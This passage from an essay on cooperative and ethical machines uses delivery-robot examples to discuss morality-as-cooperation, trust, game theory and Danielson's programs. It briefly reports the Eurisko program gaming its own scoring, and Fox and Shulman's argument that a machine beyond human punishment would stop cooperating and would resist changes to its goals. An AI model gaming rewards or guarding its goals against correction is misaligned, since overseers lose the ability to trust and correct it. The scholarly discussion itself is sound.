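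Near the end of his commentary, Loke quotes the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry, who predicts that people will regard behaviour that solves a problem of cooperation as morally good. Loke infers that cooperating machines can "in some way" be viewed as moral, but adds that this needs further thought. He also distinguishes rational cooperation from ethical cooperation. His street examples mostly show cooperation that benefits the cooperator, and he concedes that it might sometimes be ethical to cooperate to one's own disadvantage. Curry's theory might connect the two kinds of cooperation, since it treats morality as a set of arrangements that benefit their participants.

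### Curry's seven types of cooperation

Curry calls his theory *morality-as-cooperation*. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) start from games in which both players can gain. They argue that humans have repeatedly faced several problems of this kind, and that evolution and culture have supplied solutions, from instincts to institutions. The theory holds that morality is the whole collection of these solutions.

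The theory covers seven types of cooperation. In three of them, relatives help each other, groups coordinate for mutual advantage, and people exchange favours. The other four are ways for rivals to settle a conflict without an all-out fight. A rival can display strength or defer to whoever is stronger, so the theory counts bravery and respect as cooperative. Rivals can also divide what they both want, or leave it with whoever had it first.

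Several of these solutions would work for two robots on a narrow pavement. Keeping left is a form of coordination, taking turns is a form of division, and letting the robot already in the narrow stretch pass first is a way of respecting possession. But a robot that takes turns could get stuck in front of one that respects possession, so both robots need to use the same solution.

Curry and colleagues wanted to know whether people everywhere regard the seven behaviours as good. They used the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies, to study 60 societies chosen to represent all regions of the world. For each society, the archive holds at least 1,200 pages, and at least one ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and had a working knowledge of the language. The researchers extracted 3,460 paragraphs about ethics, norms and related subjects. Curry and Mullins read them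 all and noted where a paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the two had found relevant. The coders agreed only moderately at first, but resolved all their differences through discussion.

They ended up with 962 observations, of which 961 were positive:

| Behaviour | Paragraphs presenting it as good | Societies (of 60) |
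|---|---|---|
| Helping relatives | 214 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 43 |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 |
| Dividing a disputed resource | 17 | 9 |
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 |

The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a display of dominance. Seven other paragraphs recorded that the Chuuk valued respect for property.

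This is good evidence that people in very different societies approve of these behaviours, although the coding rules made positive results more likely. A paragraph that merely mentioned "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. The evidence is weakest for dividing a disputed resource, which is perhaps the closest match to robots sharing a pavement. The coders' initial agreement on this behaviour was poor because the third coder had included general praise for sharing. Some gaps probably reflect what ethnographers wrote down, since the researchers found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive.

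Curry and colleagues suggest another reason why fairness and returning favours came up less often than duties to family, group and superiors. People in these societies may have had fewer cooperative dealings with "anonymous, mobile strangers of equal status". Two robots from different firms fit that description well, so the evidence from the 60 societies may be weakest for the kind of encounter that matters most to Loke.

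### Whether all of morality is about cooperation

The study tested whether people call cooperation good. To show that morality is *whatever* solves problems of cooperation, Curry would also have to show that people do not moralise anything else. The psychologist Paul Bloom made this point in a comment published alongside the paper. He doubted that any culture is indifferent to what happens to the corpse of a loved one, or to sexual behaviour such as infidelity and bestiality. He wrote that people outraged by bestiality are hardly upset because the offender is a bad cooperator.

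The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban also cited norms that seem to make cooperation harder. Bans on selling kidneys prevent deals that would benefit both buyer and seller. They argued that the prohibition on killing cows in India has left both people and cows to starve. They also pointed out that most people judge it wrong to kill one person to save five, although saving five looks like the larger gain from cooperation.

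Curry and colleagues replied to most of these cases individually. They argued that disposing of corpses protects other people from infection, and that rules about marriage and infidelity regulate cooperation in raising children. People who will not kill cows may regard the cow as a mother, a badge of group identity, a sign of wealth, or an animal that deserves gratitude. Curry and colleagues also expect strategies for cooperation to be simple conditional rules, which would explain why moral rules sometimes have bad results, especially in situations as new as organ transplants.

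These replies are ingenious, but they show how flexible the theory is. It has seven types of cooperation, so almost any taboo can be linked to at least one of them, and the replies link the cow to four. Bloom had already wondered what would count against the theory. Curry and colleagues do offer some predictions that could fail, though they say these still need testing. For example, they expect people to moralise disgust only where avoiding something helps solve a cooperative problem, so eating rotten food should seem revolting but not wrong.

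The philosopher David Wong raised a different objection, that morality also guides individuals towards a worthwhile life, which may involve autonomy or beauty as well as getting along with others. Curry and colleagues answered that people do have such goals, but that only the cooperative ones are moral. Their answer keeps the theory intact mainly by restricting the word "moral", which someone who uses the word more broadly has no reason to accept.

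### Kuipers's account of trust

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, defends a weaker claim that may be more useful for machine ethics: morality makes cooperation possible, but it also has other functions. In *Trust and Cooperation* (2022), he reports that the philosopher Allen Buchanan uses the term "Cooperation Dogma" for the view that morality is nothing but a mechanism for encouraging cooperation. Buchanan accepts that morality began with cooperation and remains essential to it. Kuipers agrees that morality does more than this, but concentrates on how it makes cooperation possible.

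His explanation depends on trust, which he defines as a willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects others to behave well. People who cooperate are vulnerable, since a partner might contribute too little or take too much, so they will cooperate voluntarily only if they trust each other. Members of a society learn from its ethics how to be trustworthy and how to recognise others who are. The resulting trust makes cooperation possible, and cooperation produces resources that help the society and its members thrive.

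Kuipers extends this to strangers who follow the same norms. A driver can go through a green light without slowing down because other drivers almost always stop at red. Trust also simplifies planning, since the driver does not have to prepare for every car that might come from the side. A delivery robot would benefit in the same way if it could rely on other robots to keep left.

He illustrates the role of trust with a Prisoner's Dilemma about two partners in crime. If one testifies and the other stays silent, the one who testifies goes free and the other goes to jail for 4 years. They get 1 year each if both stay silent and 3 years each if both testify. Each prisoner does better by testifying whatever the other does, but the two then serve 6 years between them, the worst total. Kuipers concludes that the model has left something out. He adds a point for staying silent, which shows that a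 prisoner is trustworthy, and subtracts one for testifying:

| | Stay silent | Testify |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| Testify | −1, −3 | −4, −4 |

Now each prisoner does better by staying silent whatever the other does. One could object that this is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, but Kuipers says this is his point. He thinks the model is probably wrong when the supposedly rational choice leads to an obviously worse outcome than the alternatives.

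A designer can use the adjustment to build a machine that cooperates, but it does not show that an owner who cares only about deliveries is mistaken. Kuipers could reply that such an owner is short-sighted, since a firm known for exploiting others will get fewer chances to cooperate. He calls trustworthy behaviour "non-obvious self-interest" for this reason. This holds only to the extent that other firms can tell which robots have behaved badly.

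### Duties to those who cannot reciprocate

Many people believe they have duties to people who can give nothing in return, such as those who are very old or severely disabled. If morality exists for the sake of cooperation, it is hard to see where these duties come from.

Kuipers also uses trust to explain why communities care for people who cannot contribute. Members of a community that cares for its elderly and disabled members can trust that it will also care for them when they can no longer contribute. That trust supports cooperation by making them more willing to take part in a dangerous hunt or a war, or to forgo other opportunities in order to raise children.

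This explanation works well for misfortunes that could happen to anyone. It can even cover lifelong disability, since people may be more willing to have children if they know the community will help with a disabled child. But it makes the duty depend on what other members of the community expect rather than on the disabled person's needs. If a community could neglect a few people without anyone else losing trust in it, Kuipers's explanation would give it no reason to care for them.

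The problem is clearer with animals. A delivery robot that stops for a hedgehog gets nothing in return, because the hedgehog neither trusts the robot nor cooperates with it. The robot's owner might program it to stop anyway, because customers would dislike a firm that runs over hedgehogs. But that gives the robot no reason to stop at night when nobody is watching, and most people who think it should stop would think it should stop then too.

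Kuipers can accept this, because he does not claim that ethics serves only trust and cooperation. But if ethics also serves other purposes, a machine could solve every problem of cooperation it meets and still behave badly, so the argument at the start of this section fails as stated. It can show at most that cooperating is one part of behaving morally. That is enough for Loke, who describes being cooperative as "one aspect of the machines behaving ethically".

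### From a function to a duty

Even if the function of morality is to promote cooperation, it does not follow that anyone ought to cooperate. People probably evolved a taste for sugar because it led them to ripe fruit, but that does not give anyone a duty to eat sweets. Explaining why people have moral beliefs does not show that those beliefs are true.

Popular accounts of the theory can blur the difference between what people think is right and what is right. A summary published by ProSocial World (2018) states that everyone agrees that cooperating is the right thing to do. The evidence from the 60 societies supports something close to this as a description of what people think, but it does not show that they are correct. The agreement is also about how people should treat each other, not how one firm's robot should treat another's.

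Bloom's comment also points to a gap between cooperating and acting morally. Rats and dogs cooperate, and respond differently to those who cooperate and those who do not, but presumably have no notion of right and wrong. So solving problems of cooperation does not seem to be enough for morality. A delivery robot that follows a rule for giving way is much like the dog in this respect, or less advanced. Kuipers would not even call every such system cooperative. He excludes the nodes that pass data around the internet because they have too little freedom to choose actions in pursuit of their own goals. A delivery robot that plans its own route is more likely to count as cooperative, but even then it may not be acting morally in Bloom's sense.

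Defenders of the theory have several replies to the objection that morality's function does not establish a duty. Curry and colleagues say that moral judgements seem objective because there are objective facts about what promotes cooperation. This is true, but there are also objective facts about what promotes theft, and they give nobody a reason to steal. Kuipers's appeal to self-interest does give people a reason to cooperate, but only while cooperating benefits them.

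A better reply is to accept that the duty depends on an aim. Anyone who wants pavements that robots and people can share has a reason to want robots that cooperate. Nearly everyone who uses a pavement has that aim, which is probably enough to justify a city in requiring robots to cooperate. But a machine's owner may not share the aim, so this reply does not support Loke's charge that an uncooperative machine is unethical. Loke would also need a moral premise, such as that it is wrong to obstruct other people for one's own convenience, or Kant's objection to making an exception of oneself.

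### Waser's proposal

In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, Mark Waser (2014) of the Digital Wisdom Institute agrees with David Hume that facts alone never settle what one ought to do. Waser argues that an intention supplies what is missing, because once an agent has a goal, some actions serve it and others do not. Waser therefore wants to build machines whose governing goal is "to suppress or regulate selfishness and make cooperative social life possible", which is how the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt defines morality.

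A machine with this goal has a reason to cooperate. But its designers still have to choose the goal, and Waser chooses this one largely on the grounds that it would be safer for everyone.

Waser's design sets the goal from the top down and reinforces it from below with emotions such as guilt and shame. He wants the machine to be unable to alter these emotions, just as people cannot simply switch off their guilt. His example of what could go wrong is Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that invented its own rules of thumb and scored how useful they were. One rule earned a nearly perfect score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable. The programmers eventually had to put a small part of the code where Eurisko could not change it.

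Waser would measure how moral an action is by scoring its effects on goals that nearly every agent has, including survival, self-improvement, efficiency and belonging to a community. An action scores well if it helps *other* selves achieve these goals. He insists that it should not matter whether a self is made of flesh or silicon, so a machine's survival would count in the same way as a person's.

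Waser contrasts this with the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Waser, Yudkowsky mainly wants to reduce the risk that AI poses to humanity. Yudkowsky holds that human needs should always take priority over those of machines, and would prefer to build a powerful optimisation process that is not a self. The process would aim at what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Waser calls this selfish and objects that it would save humanity no matter how many other civilisations had to be sacrificed. He thinks a reputation for such selfishness would put humanity in greater danger.

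The disagreement matters only if machines are selves with needs. If engineers can build capable machines that are not selves, putting people first neglects nobody's needs. Waser argued in 2014 that engineers could not, because a machine without intentions of its own breaks down outside a closed, fully specified environment. Delivery robots now work on open streets, though with some mishaps, and they probably don't have intentions of their own in Waser's sense. For them, Yudkowsky's priority seems right, and a robot should sacrifice itself rather than injure a pedestrian.

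If machines did have selves, Waser's case for equal treatment would be somewhat persuasive, since it is hard to ask someone to cooperate while telling them that their interests will always come last. But equal treatment would also create a problem that human ethics has never faced, because a firm could copy a machine thousands of times. If every copy counted as much as a person, the copies' interests could outweigh those of the people of a town.

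### Machines with no need to cooperate

Waser has also claimed that intelligent machines would come to cooperate without being designed to. In 2008 he argued that any agent with enough foresight would realise that it cannot disregard others for long before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". Waser reports that Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman asked in reply what would happen if the machine were too powerful for humans to threaten.

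Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways greater intelligence might make a machine kinder to people. The machine might find kindness useful, acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that none of these can be relied on unless designers deliberately bring it about.

The argument about usefulness applies most directly to cooperation. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) summarises a talk in which Fox said that this sort of benevolence depends on whether others can monitor, punish and reward the agent. Suppose a machine gains *g* by exploiting people, they catch and punish it with probability *p*, and it loses *L* when punished. Cooperating serves its interests only if *pL* exceeds *g*. As the machine becomes more powerful, *p* and *L* shrink towards zero,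 but *g* does not.

People sometimes begin cooperating because it benefits them and end up valuing it for its own sake. According to an article on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, Fox and Shulman do not expect this of a powerful machine, because an agent that changes its goals usually becomes less likely to achieve the ones it has now. A machine that understood this would try to keep its goals as they are.

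Waser replies that a diverse group of agents does better than a single immense one, so sociability will eventually prove the stronger drive even in a machine that nobody can threaten. He concedes that a badly designed machine could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem. This grants most of what Fox and Shulman need, because people might not survive until sociability prevails. The same risk explains why Waser wants to build morality into machines, and why he adds a rule that no machine should want to be without peers.

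A delivery robot cannot ignore people, because they can tip it over. But the argument depends on relative power, not intelligence, so it can also apply to firms. If one firm ran nearly all the robots in a city, its robots could refuse to make way for the few owned by smaller firms, which could do little about it. Waser himself worries about large corporations that behave like sociopaths. An ethic based on mutual benefit protects the weaker party least when that party has little to offer or withhold.

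### Leben's maximin rule

Even machines that all aim to make cooperation possible need a rule for sharing its benefits. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another to earn a sum of money. The player who did more thought a three-to-one split was fairer, while the other preferred an equal split as the fairer one. The owners of delivery robots would probably disagree in the same way.

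The philosopher Derek Leben proposes a rule in his 2018 book *Ethics for Robots*. He thinks that moral judgement evolved to solve problems of cooperation among self-interested individuals, and that we can therefore compare moral theories by how well they solve such problems. He argues that the *maximin* rule does best. It selects the outcome whose worst-off party fares best. Leben takes it from John Rawls, who held that people would choose principles of this kind if they did not know what position in society they would occupy. (Game theorists also use "maximin" for a strategy that protects a player against its own worst result. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, that strategy is to defect.)

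The following Prisoner's Dilemma shows how the rule differs from adding up everyone's welfare. As before, the two delivery firms can keep their robots to one side of the pavement or run them down the middle, but now a firm that defects alone gets 7:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 7 |
| Defect | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

The total payoff is 6 if both firms cooperate, 7 if only one defects, and 2 if both defect. A rule that maximises total welfare therefore selects exploitation, with one firm taking everything. The worst-off firm gets 3 if both cooperate, 0 if only one defects, and 1 if both defect, so maximin selects mutual cooperation. The two rules disagree only when a lone defector gets more than 6, so with the earlier payoff of 5, both would select cooperation.

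Kuipers's approach would also need adjusting for this game. If a machine gains *t* for cooperating and loses *t* for defecting, then against a cooperator it gets 3 + *t* by cooperating and 7 − *t* by defecting. It will cooperate only if *t* is more than 2, so the single point that was enough for the prisoners is too little here.

The game illustrates the economist John Harsanyi's objection to Rawls's use of maximin. Someone with an equal chance of being either firm would expect 3.5 on average from exploitation and only 3 from mutual cooperation, so a person behind Rawls's veil might well choose exploitation. Maximin also ignores how much the better-off gain, so it ranks 3 each above an outcome in which one firm gets 2.9 and the other gets 100.

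A defender can answer Harsanyi by returning to the function of morality. The exploited firm gets 0, but it would get 1 if both firms defected, so it has no reason to accept the arrangement. A rule that sometimes leaves a party worse off than having no rule is a poor way to sustain cooperation among the self-interested. This is a good reason to reject exploitation, but it does not single out maximin. Choosing the outcome with the highest product of payoffs would also select mutual cooperation, since the products are 9 for mutual cooperation, 0 for exploitation and 1 for mutual defection. If the firms meet every day, they could take turns defecting and average 3.5 each, which maximin would prefer to constant cooperation.

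A single machine chooses only its own move, not the outcome. If a machine that follows maximin expects the other to cooperate, it cooperates, because the worst payoff is then 3 rather than 0. If it expects the other to defect, it defects, because the worst payoff is then 1 rather than 0. It is therefore a *conditional cooperator*, an agent that cooperates only with those that will cooperate with it. A machine that maximises total welfare instead defects against a cooperator, for a total of 7 rather than 6, and cooperates with a defector, for a total of 7 rather than 2.

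## What a cooperative machine should do when others do not cooperate

A conditional cooperator has to predict what the other machine will do, and sometimes it will be wrong. Loke's "cooperate first" rule needs no prediction, but he admits that if the other machine fails to cooperate, through fault or malice, the machine that tried to cooperate might end up worse off. For example, a delivery robot might pull over to let another robot pass, but the other robot's sensors have failed and it never moves on. Or another firm might notice that the delivery robot always pulls over, and program its own robots to drive straight at it.

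### How likely cooperation has to be

Loke writes the payoffs of the Stag Hunt as *p* for each hunter if they hunt the stag together, *q* for hunting rabbits, and *r* for hunting the stag alone, where *p* > *q* > *r*. If the other hunter will hunt the stag with probability *x*, hunting the stag brings *xp* + (1 − *x*)*r* on average, and hunting rabbits brings *q*. Hunting the stag is therefore better only if

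*x* > (*q* − *r*) / (*p* − *r*).

The numerator is what a hunter loses by relying on a partner who does not come. The denominator is that loss plus *p* − *q*, the hunter's gain if the partner comes. With the earlier payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, the threshold is 75%. If a rabbit is worth only 1, the threshold falls to 25%.

Both versions are Stag Hunts in which the hunters do best if they cooperate, but a machine that is unsure of its partner should behave differently in each. If the common radio protocol for passing in narrow places works in 60% of a city's robots, a robot that relies on it averages 2.4 per meeting, which is worse than a safe payoff of 3 but better than a safe payoff of 1. A designer who builds in "cooperate first" is betting that *x* will be above the threshold wherever the robot goes. The bet can fail without any malice, for example if every firm installs the protocol but three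 radios in ten are broken. Then *x* is 70%, and relying on the protocol is still a mistake when the safe payoff is 3.

When cooperation works only if everyone takes part, it becomes riskier as the number of partners grows. Suppose robots moving through a narrow stretch in single file need every robot to join the line, and each of the five others has a 90% chance of joining. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five join is only 59%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same point about a lake that a single polluter could spoil. If each of many users is as likely as not to cooperate, only "a very trusting fool" would think it rational to cooperate.

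A machine might also have no idea how likely its partner is to cooperate. It could treat cooperation and non-cooperation as equally likely, in which case it should hunt the rabbit when the rabbit is worth 3 and the stag when the rabbit is worth 1. Or it could choose the action with the least bad worst case, which is hunting the rabbit in every Stag Hunt. This second approach seems too cautious here, because it suits games in which the other player gains from the machine's losses, whereas a fellow stag hunter wants the hunt to succeed.

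The risk largely disappears if one machine can visibly go first. Once a hunter has committed to the stag, the other does best by joining in, and the first hunter can foresee this. So "cooperate first", taken literally to mean moving first, is good advice in a Stag Hunt but poor advice in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. If the first farmer helps with the neighbour's harvest today, the neighbour has nothing to gain by helping tomorrow, so neither helps and both lose their crops.

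In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no value of *x* is high enough, because defecting gives a machine a higher payoff whatever the other machine does. Better predictions will therefore not make cooperation the better choice. Cooperation can have the higher payoff only if the other machine's choice depends on one's own.

### Gauthier's argument for constraint

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that self-interest can justify cooperating even in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. He compared dispositions instead of single acts. A *straightforward maximiser* always takes the action that benefits it most at the time, so it exploits anyone it can. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with those who will cooperate in return and defects against everyone else, which makes it a conditional cooperator. If nobody could tell the two apart, the straightforward maximiser would do better. But people can often predict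 what others will do, so a constrained maximiser gets opportunities to cooperate that a known exploiter does not.

The pavement version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, shows how good the recognition has to be. Let *c* be the share of robots that are conditional cooperators, and let the rest be defectors. Two conditional cooperators recognise each other and cooperate with probability *a*, and a defector fools a conditional cooperator with probability *b*. In all other meetings, both robots defect. The average payoffs are then:

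- conditional cooperator: 1 + 2*ca* − (1 − *c*)*b*
- defector: 1 + 4*cb*

Suppose that half the robots are conditional cooperators and that they recognise each other nine times in ten. If defectors fool them in two meetings out of ten, conditional cooperators get an average payoff of 1.8 and defectors get 1.4. If defectors fool them in four meetings out of ten, conditional cooperators average 1.7 and defectors average 1.8. Conditional cooperators also do worse when there are few of them. If only one robot in ten is a conditional cooperator, defectors do slightly better even if they fool conditional cooperators in only two meetings out of ten.

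Gauthier's argument has a well-known difficulty when applied to people. Someone who has convinced others of an intention to cooperate could still gain by dropping it at the last moment, so it is unclear why the others should believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds conditional strategies more convincing for designing agents that will play the game. A designer can settle the machine's disposition in advance and leave it no last-moment choice. Gauthier's argument may therefore work better for delivery robots than for people, although a firm that can update its robots' software overnight could still change their disposition.

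### Danielson's programs

Danielson built on Gauthier's idea in his 1992 book. His agents are Prolog programs that can read and run each other before they choose. Some are conditional cooperators like Gauthier's, and some are straightforward maximisers, which in their simplest form defect against everyone. Others are *unconditional cooperators*, which cooperate with everyone, or *reciprocal cooperators*, which cooperate only with programs whose cooperation depends on their own and defect if the other program would cooperate anyway.

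Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, uses two merchants to illustrate the difference between a conditional and a reciprocal cooperator. A conditionally cooperative merchant always sells at a fair price. A reciprocally cooperative merchant sells at a fair price only to customers who bargain, and overcharges everyone else.

With the pavement payoffs, the kind of program in each row would earn the following against the kind in each column:

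| | Unconditional | Maximiser | Conditional | Reciprocal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Maximiser | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Conditional | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Reciprocal | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

In Danielson's own tournament, moral robots also did better than amoral competitors in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, according to the publisher's summary of *Artificial Morality*. In the table, the reciprocal cooperator outscores the conditional one only because it exploits the unconditional cooperator. The two earn the same against every other opponent.

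Programs that decide by reading each other's code may never reach a decision. Suppose two conditional cooperators each run the other's code to find out whether it will cooperate. The first program runs the second, which runs the first, which runs the second again, and neither ever chooses a move. Other pairs have no consistent outcome, such as a program that copies its opponent's move and one that does the opposite of its opponent's move. Danielson therefore built approximations of the conditional and reciprocal cooperators that cooperate with their own copies, although they fail to reach a decision with some opponents.

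*Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* objects more generally that completely transparent decision procedures are logically inconsistent, and that creatures cannot evolve physical features that reliably signal how they will behave. A plausible reason for the second claim is that exploiters would evolve the same features, much as a dishonest firm could paint a "cooperative robot" badge on its machines. However, partial transparency is consistent and can produce conditional cooperation. It is also the most we could expect between delivery robots, since firms are unlikely to let competitors run their code.

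To break the deadlocks, Philipps suggests that two players who follow the same rule should cooperate whenever that rule does not settle what they should do. He notes that Danielson had proposed a more restricted rule of this kind, which requires robots to recognise only that they are alike. But it would not have helped the two robots in Balashikha, which were both already trying to give way.

### The "moral monster"

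Gauthier objected that the reciprocal cooperator is a "moral monster", and Danielson devoted a chapter to the objection. People understandably dislike the reciprocal cooperator because it treats others well if they threaten to retaliate and takes advantage of those who would never harm it.

Philipps reports that Danielson's defence concerns effects on a whole population. By cooperating with unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators support them and so indirectly support the straightforward maximisers that exploit them. Reciprocal cooperators would drive out both the unconditional cooperators and the maximisers. Philipps compares this to Gauthier's example of a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes have nothing to eat.

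The table supports the factual part of this defence. Suppose half of a city's robots are unconditional cooperators, 30% are conditional cooperators and 20% defect. If each is equally likely to meet any other, unconditional cooperators average 2.4, conditional cooperators 2.6 and defectors 3. Defectors outscore conditional cooperators whenever unconditional cooperators outnumber conditional ones. If reciprocal cooperators replace the conditional ones, defectors still average 3, but reciprocal cooperators average 3.6, and they would stay ahead of defectors however many unconditional cooperators there were. The change hurts unconditional cooperators, whose average falls to 1.5.

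Philipps accepts that the reasoning is rational but not that it is moral. He writes that applying it to people would mean eliminating the careless to deprive profiteers of an income, or getting rid of asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack. He argues that a state that accepted such arguments as binding would no longer be a moral entity.

His examples are less damaging when the "rabbits" are delivery robots. If a reciprocal cooperator drives out an unconditional one, the loser's owner may only lose some money and reprogram it. But the reciprocal cooperator still profits from teaching this lesson, and its owner could teach it by warning the other firm instead. Exploiting a machine because it cooperates also conflicts with the strongest part of the Kantian case, the objection to making an exception of oneself.

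It is also doubtful that exploiting trusting agents is the most rational policy. When two reciprocal cooperators meet, neither can safely commit first, because each knows that the other exploits anyone who cooperates unconditionally. Philipps suggests that passing up some chances to exploit people can be more rational because it builds trust. He cites Max Weber's account of American department stores, which prospered because customers could trust the price without bargaining. According to Weber, the original reasons for fixed prices were religious and moral.

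Philipps doubts that anyone can find a rule that is the most moral and the most rational once and for all, because someone can always respond with a more elaborate one. Four rules depend on what the other player will do. Sixteen depend on which of those four rules the other player follows, and the reciprocal cooperator's rule is one of the sixteen. The next level has 65,536, including one that refuses to cooperate with reciprocal cooperators and cooperates with everyone else. Danielson (2002) later reports in *Competition among cooperators* that a wide variety of reciprocal strategies survive evolutionary pressure, which also suggests that success will not identify a single best policy. A designer therefore needs some other reason to choose among them, and the objection to exploiting cooperators is a good candidate.

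### Meeting again

Axelrod's programs could not read each other, but they met repeatedly. The program that won both of his tournaments, *tit for tat*, was also the simplest. It cooperates at the first meeting and then copies whatever its opponent did last time. Over ten meetings with the pavement payoffs, a robot that plays tit for tat earns 9 against a robot that always defects, which earns 14. Two robots that both play tit for tat earn 30 each. Tit for tat never outscores its opponent in a match, but it wins tournaments because it scores so well with others that cooperate.

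This strategy is probably the closest in this literature to Loke's rule, since it calls for cooperation and allows alternatives if problems arise. A persistent defector can exploit it only once, which leaves the strategy's payoff 1 lower than if it had defected from the start.

Danielson did not count this as morality. He thought a robot that cooperates for the sake of later gains is still pursuing its own interests, so the real test is a dilemma that offers no future gain. The robot's motive hardly matters to a city that wants clear pavements, but whether the robots will meet again matters a good deal. Suppose a robot defects once against tit for tat and then cooperates to restore good relations. It earns 5 at the first meeting and 0 at the next, instead of 3 at each. If the chance of a next meeting is *w*, defecting gains 2 now and loses 3*w* on average later. Constant cooperation is therefore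 better only if *w* is above two thirds.

Two delivery robots in a large city may well not meet often enough to sustain cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the prospect of meeting again has been used to explain why people are more courteous in a village than in a metropolis. A robot could make up for the lack of repeated meetings by treating a competitor's whole fleet as one opponent, because two fleets meet constantly even if two particular robots do not. Robots could also share records of how others behaved. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025) describes this second method as indirect reciprocity, or helping those who help others, which is possible when observers witness encounters and keep track of reputations. Both methods can be unfair to a robot whose bad record comes from one faulty sensor or from another robot in its fleet.

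Tit for tat also works less well in groups. Suppose five firms share a charging dock, and each can pay 1 towards its upkeep. Every payment produces benefits worth 3, which all five share equally. If everyone pays, each firm gains 2. If one firm stops paying, it gains 2.4 and the others gain 1.4. If a conditional cooperator then withholds its own payment, the free-rider's gain falls to 1.8, but the gain of the three firms that still pay falls to 0.8. The same would happen in a shared fishery like GovSim's, where an agent that overfishes to punish one greedy neighbour leaves fewer fish for everybody. In groups, fining or excluding the free-rider is better than retaliating in kind.

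### When nobody gives way

Retaliation is worst when it would block the pavement. If neither of two oncoming robots gives way, both are stuck, which is worse for each than giving way alone. Game theorists call this game *Chicken*, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. It might have these payoffs:

| | Give way | Hold the middle |
|---|---|---|
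| Give way | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| Hold the middle | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |

In Chicken, a robot facing another that will not move gets a payoff of 2 if it gives way and 1 if it stands its ground. Conditional cooperation, which looks sensible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, therefore hurts the robot that practises it here. Philipps calls someone who follows this policy in Chicken "the Righteous", and gives the example of a driver who enters a junction on a green light despite seeing another car approaching from the side.

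Always giving way rewards robots that never do. The policy that does well in Chicken, which Philipps calls "the Bully", is to yield to tough opponents and push past soft ones. He concludes that lawmakers may have more reason to intervene in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because fewer policies in Chicken are both moral and rational.

A robot can give way to a bully, record the incident and have its owner complain later to the other firm or to the city. Giving way keeps the pavement open for everyone else, but this approach works only if somebody acts on the complaint.

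### Learning agents with moral rewards

Danielson wrote his agents' principles by hand. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) let agents learn how to play by trial and error, and gave them rewards that represent different moral theories. A selfish agent learned from its own payoffs. The other five learned from these rewards:

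| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | own payoff + other's payoff |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against an opponent that cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 − (difference between the payoffs ÷ sum of the payoffs) |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Mixed | half the equality reward, plus 0.5 for cooperating |

Each pair of agents played 10,000 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or a Volunteer's Dilemma. (The Volunteer's Dilemma is another name for Chicken, and its payoffs were those in the table above for giving way.) Each agent could see only what both had done in the previous round. The agents chose at random at first, then relied more and more on what they had learned. The researchers ran every pairing 100 times and recorded what the agents were doing at the end.

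The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents cooperated with each other in every run of all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the selfish agent exploited all four in every run. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, selfish and equality agents exploited them in 56–57% of runs. In the Stag Hunt, the selfish agent exploited others in at most 43% of runs and cooperated with these four in more than 55%. Its exploitation there was a failure to learn, since it got 4 by defecting and would have got 5 by cooperating.

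The reward formulas explain most of this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Tennant and colleagues used, the two payoffs add up to 6 if both agents cooperate, 5 if one does and 4 if neither does. A utilitarian agent facing a defector therefore raises the total from 4 to 5 by cooperating, even though its own payoff drops from 2 to 1. The kind agent gets its reward whenever it cooperates, whoever its partner is. The mixed agent gets 0.7 for cooperating with a defector and 0.5 for defecting, so its concern for equality did not protect it. The researchers found that only a very high weight on equality made it more defensive.

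The deontological agent's failure is more revealing, because its reward was supposed to represent a norm of conditional cooperation but covers only half of it. The agent loses 5 for defecting against a cooperator, but after the opponent has defected it gets 0 whatever it does. So it had no incentive to retaliate and no direct incentive to cooperate, and may have cooperated with defectors only because of how the program broke ties. A designer who wants a conditional cooperator also has to reward it for defecting against defectors.

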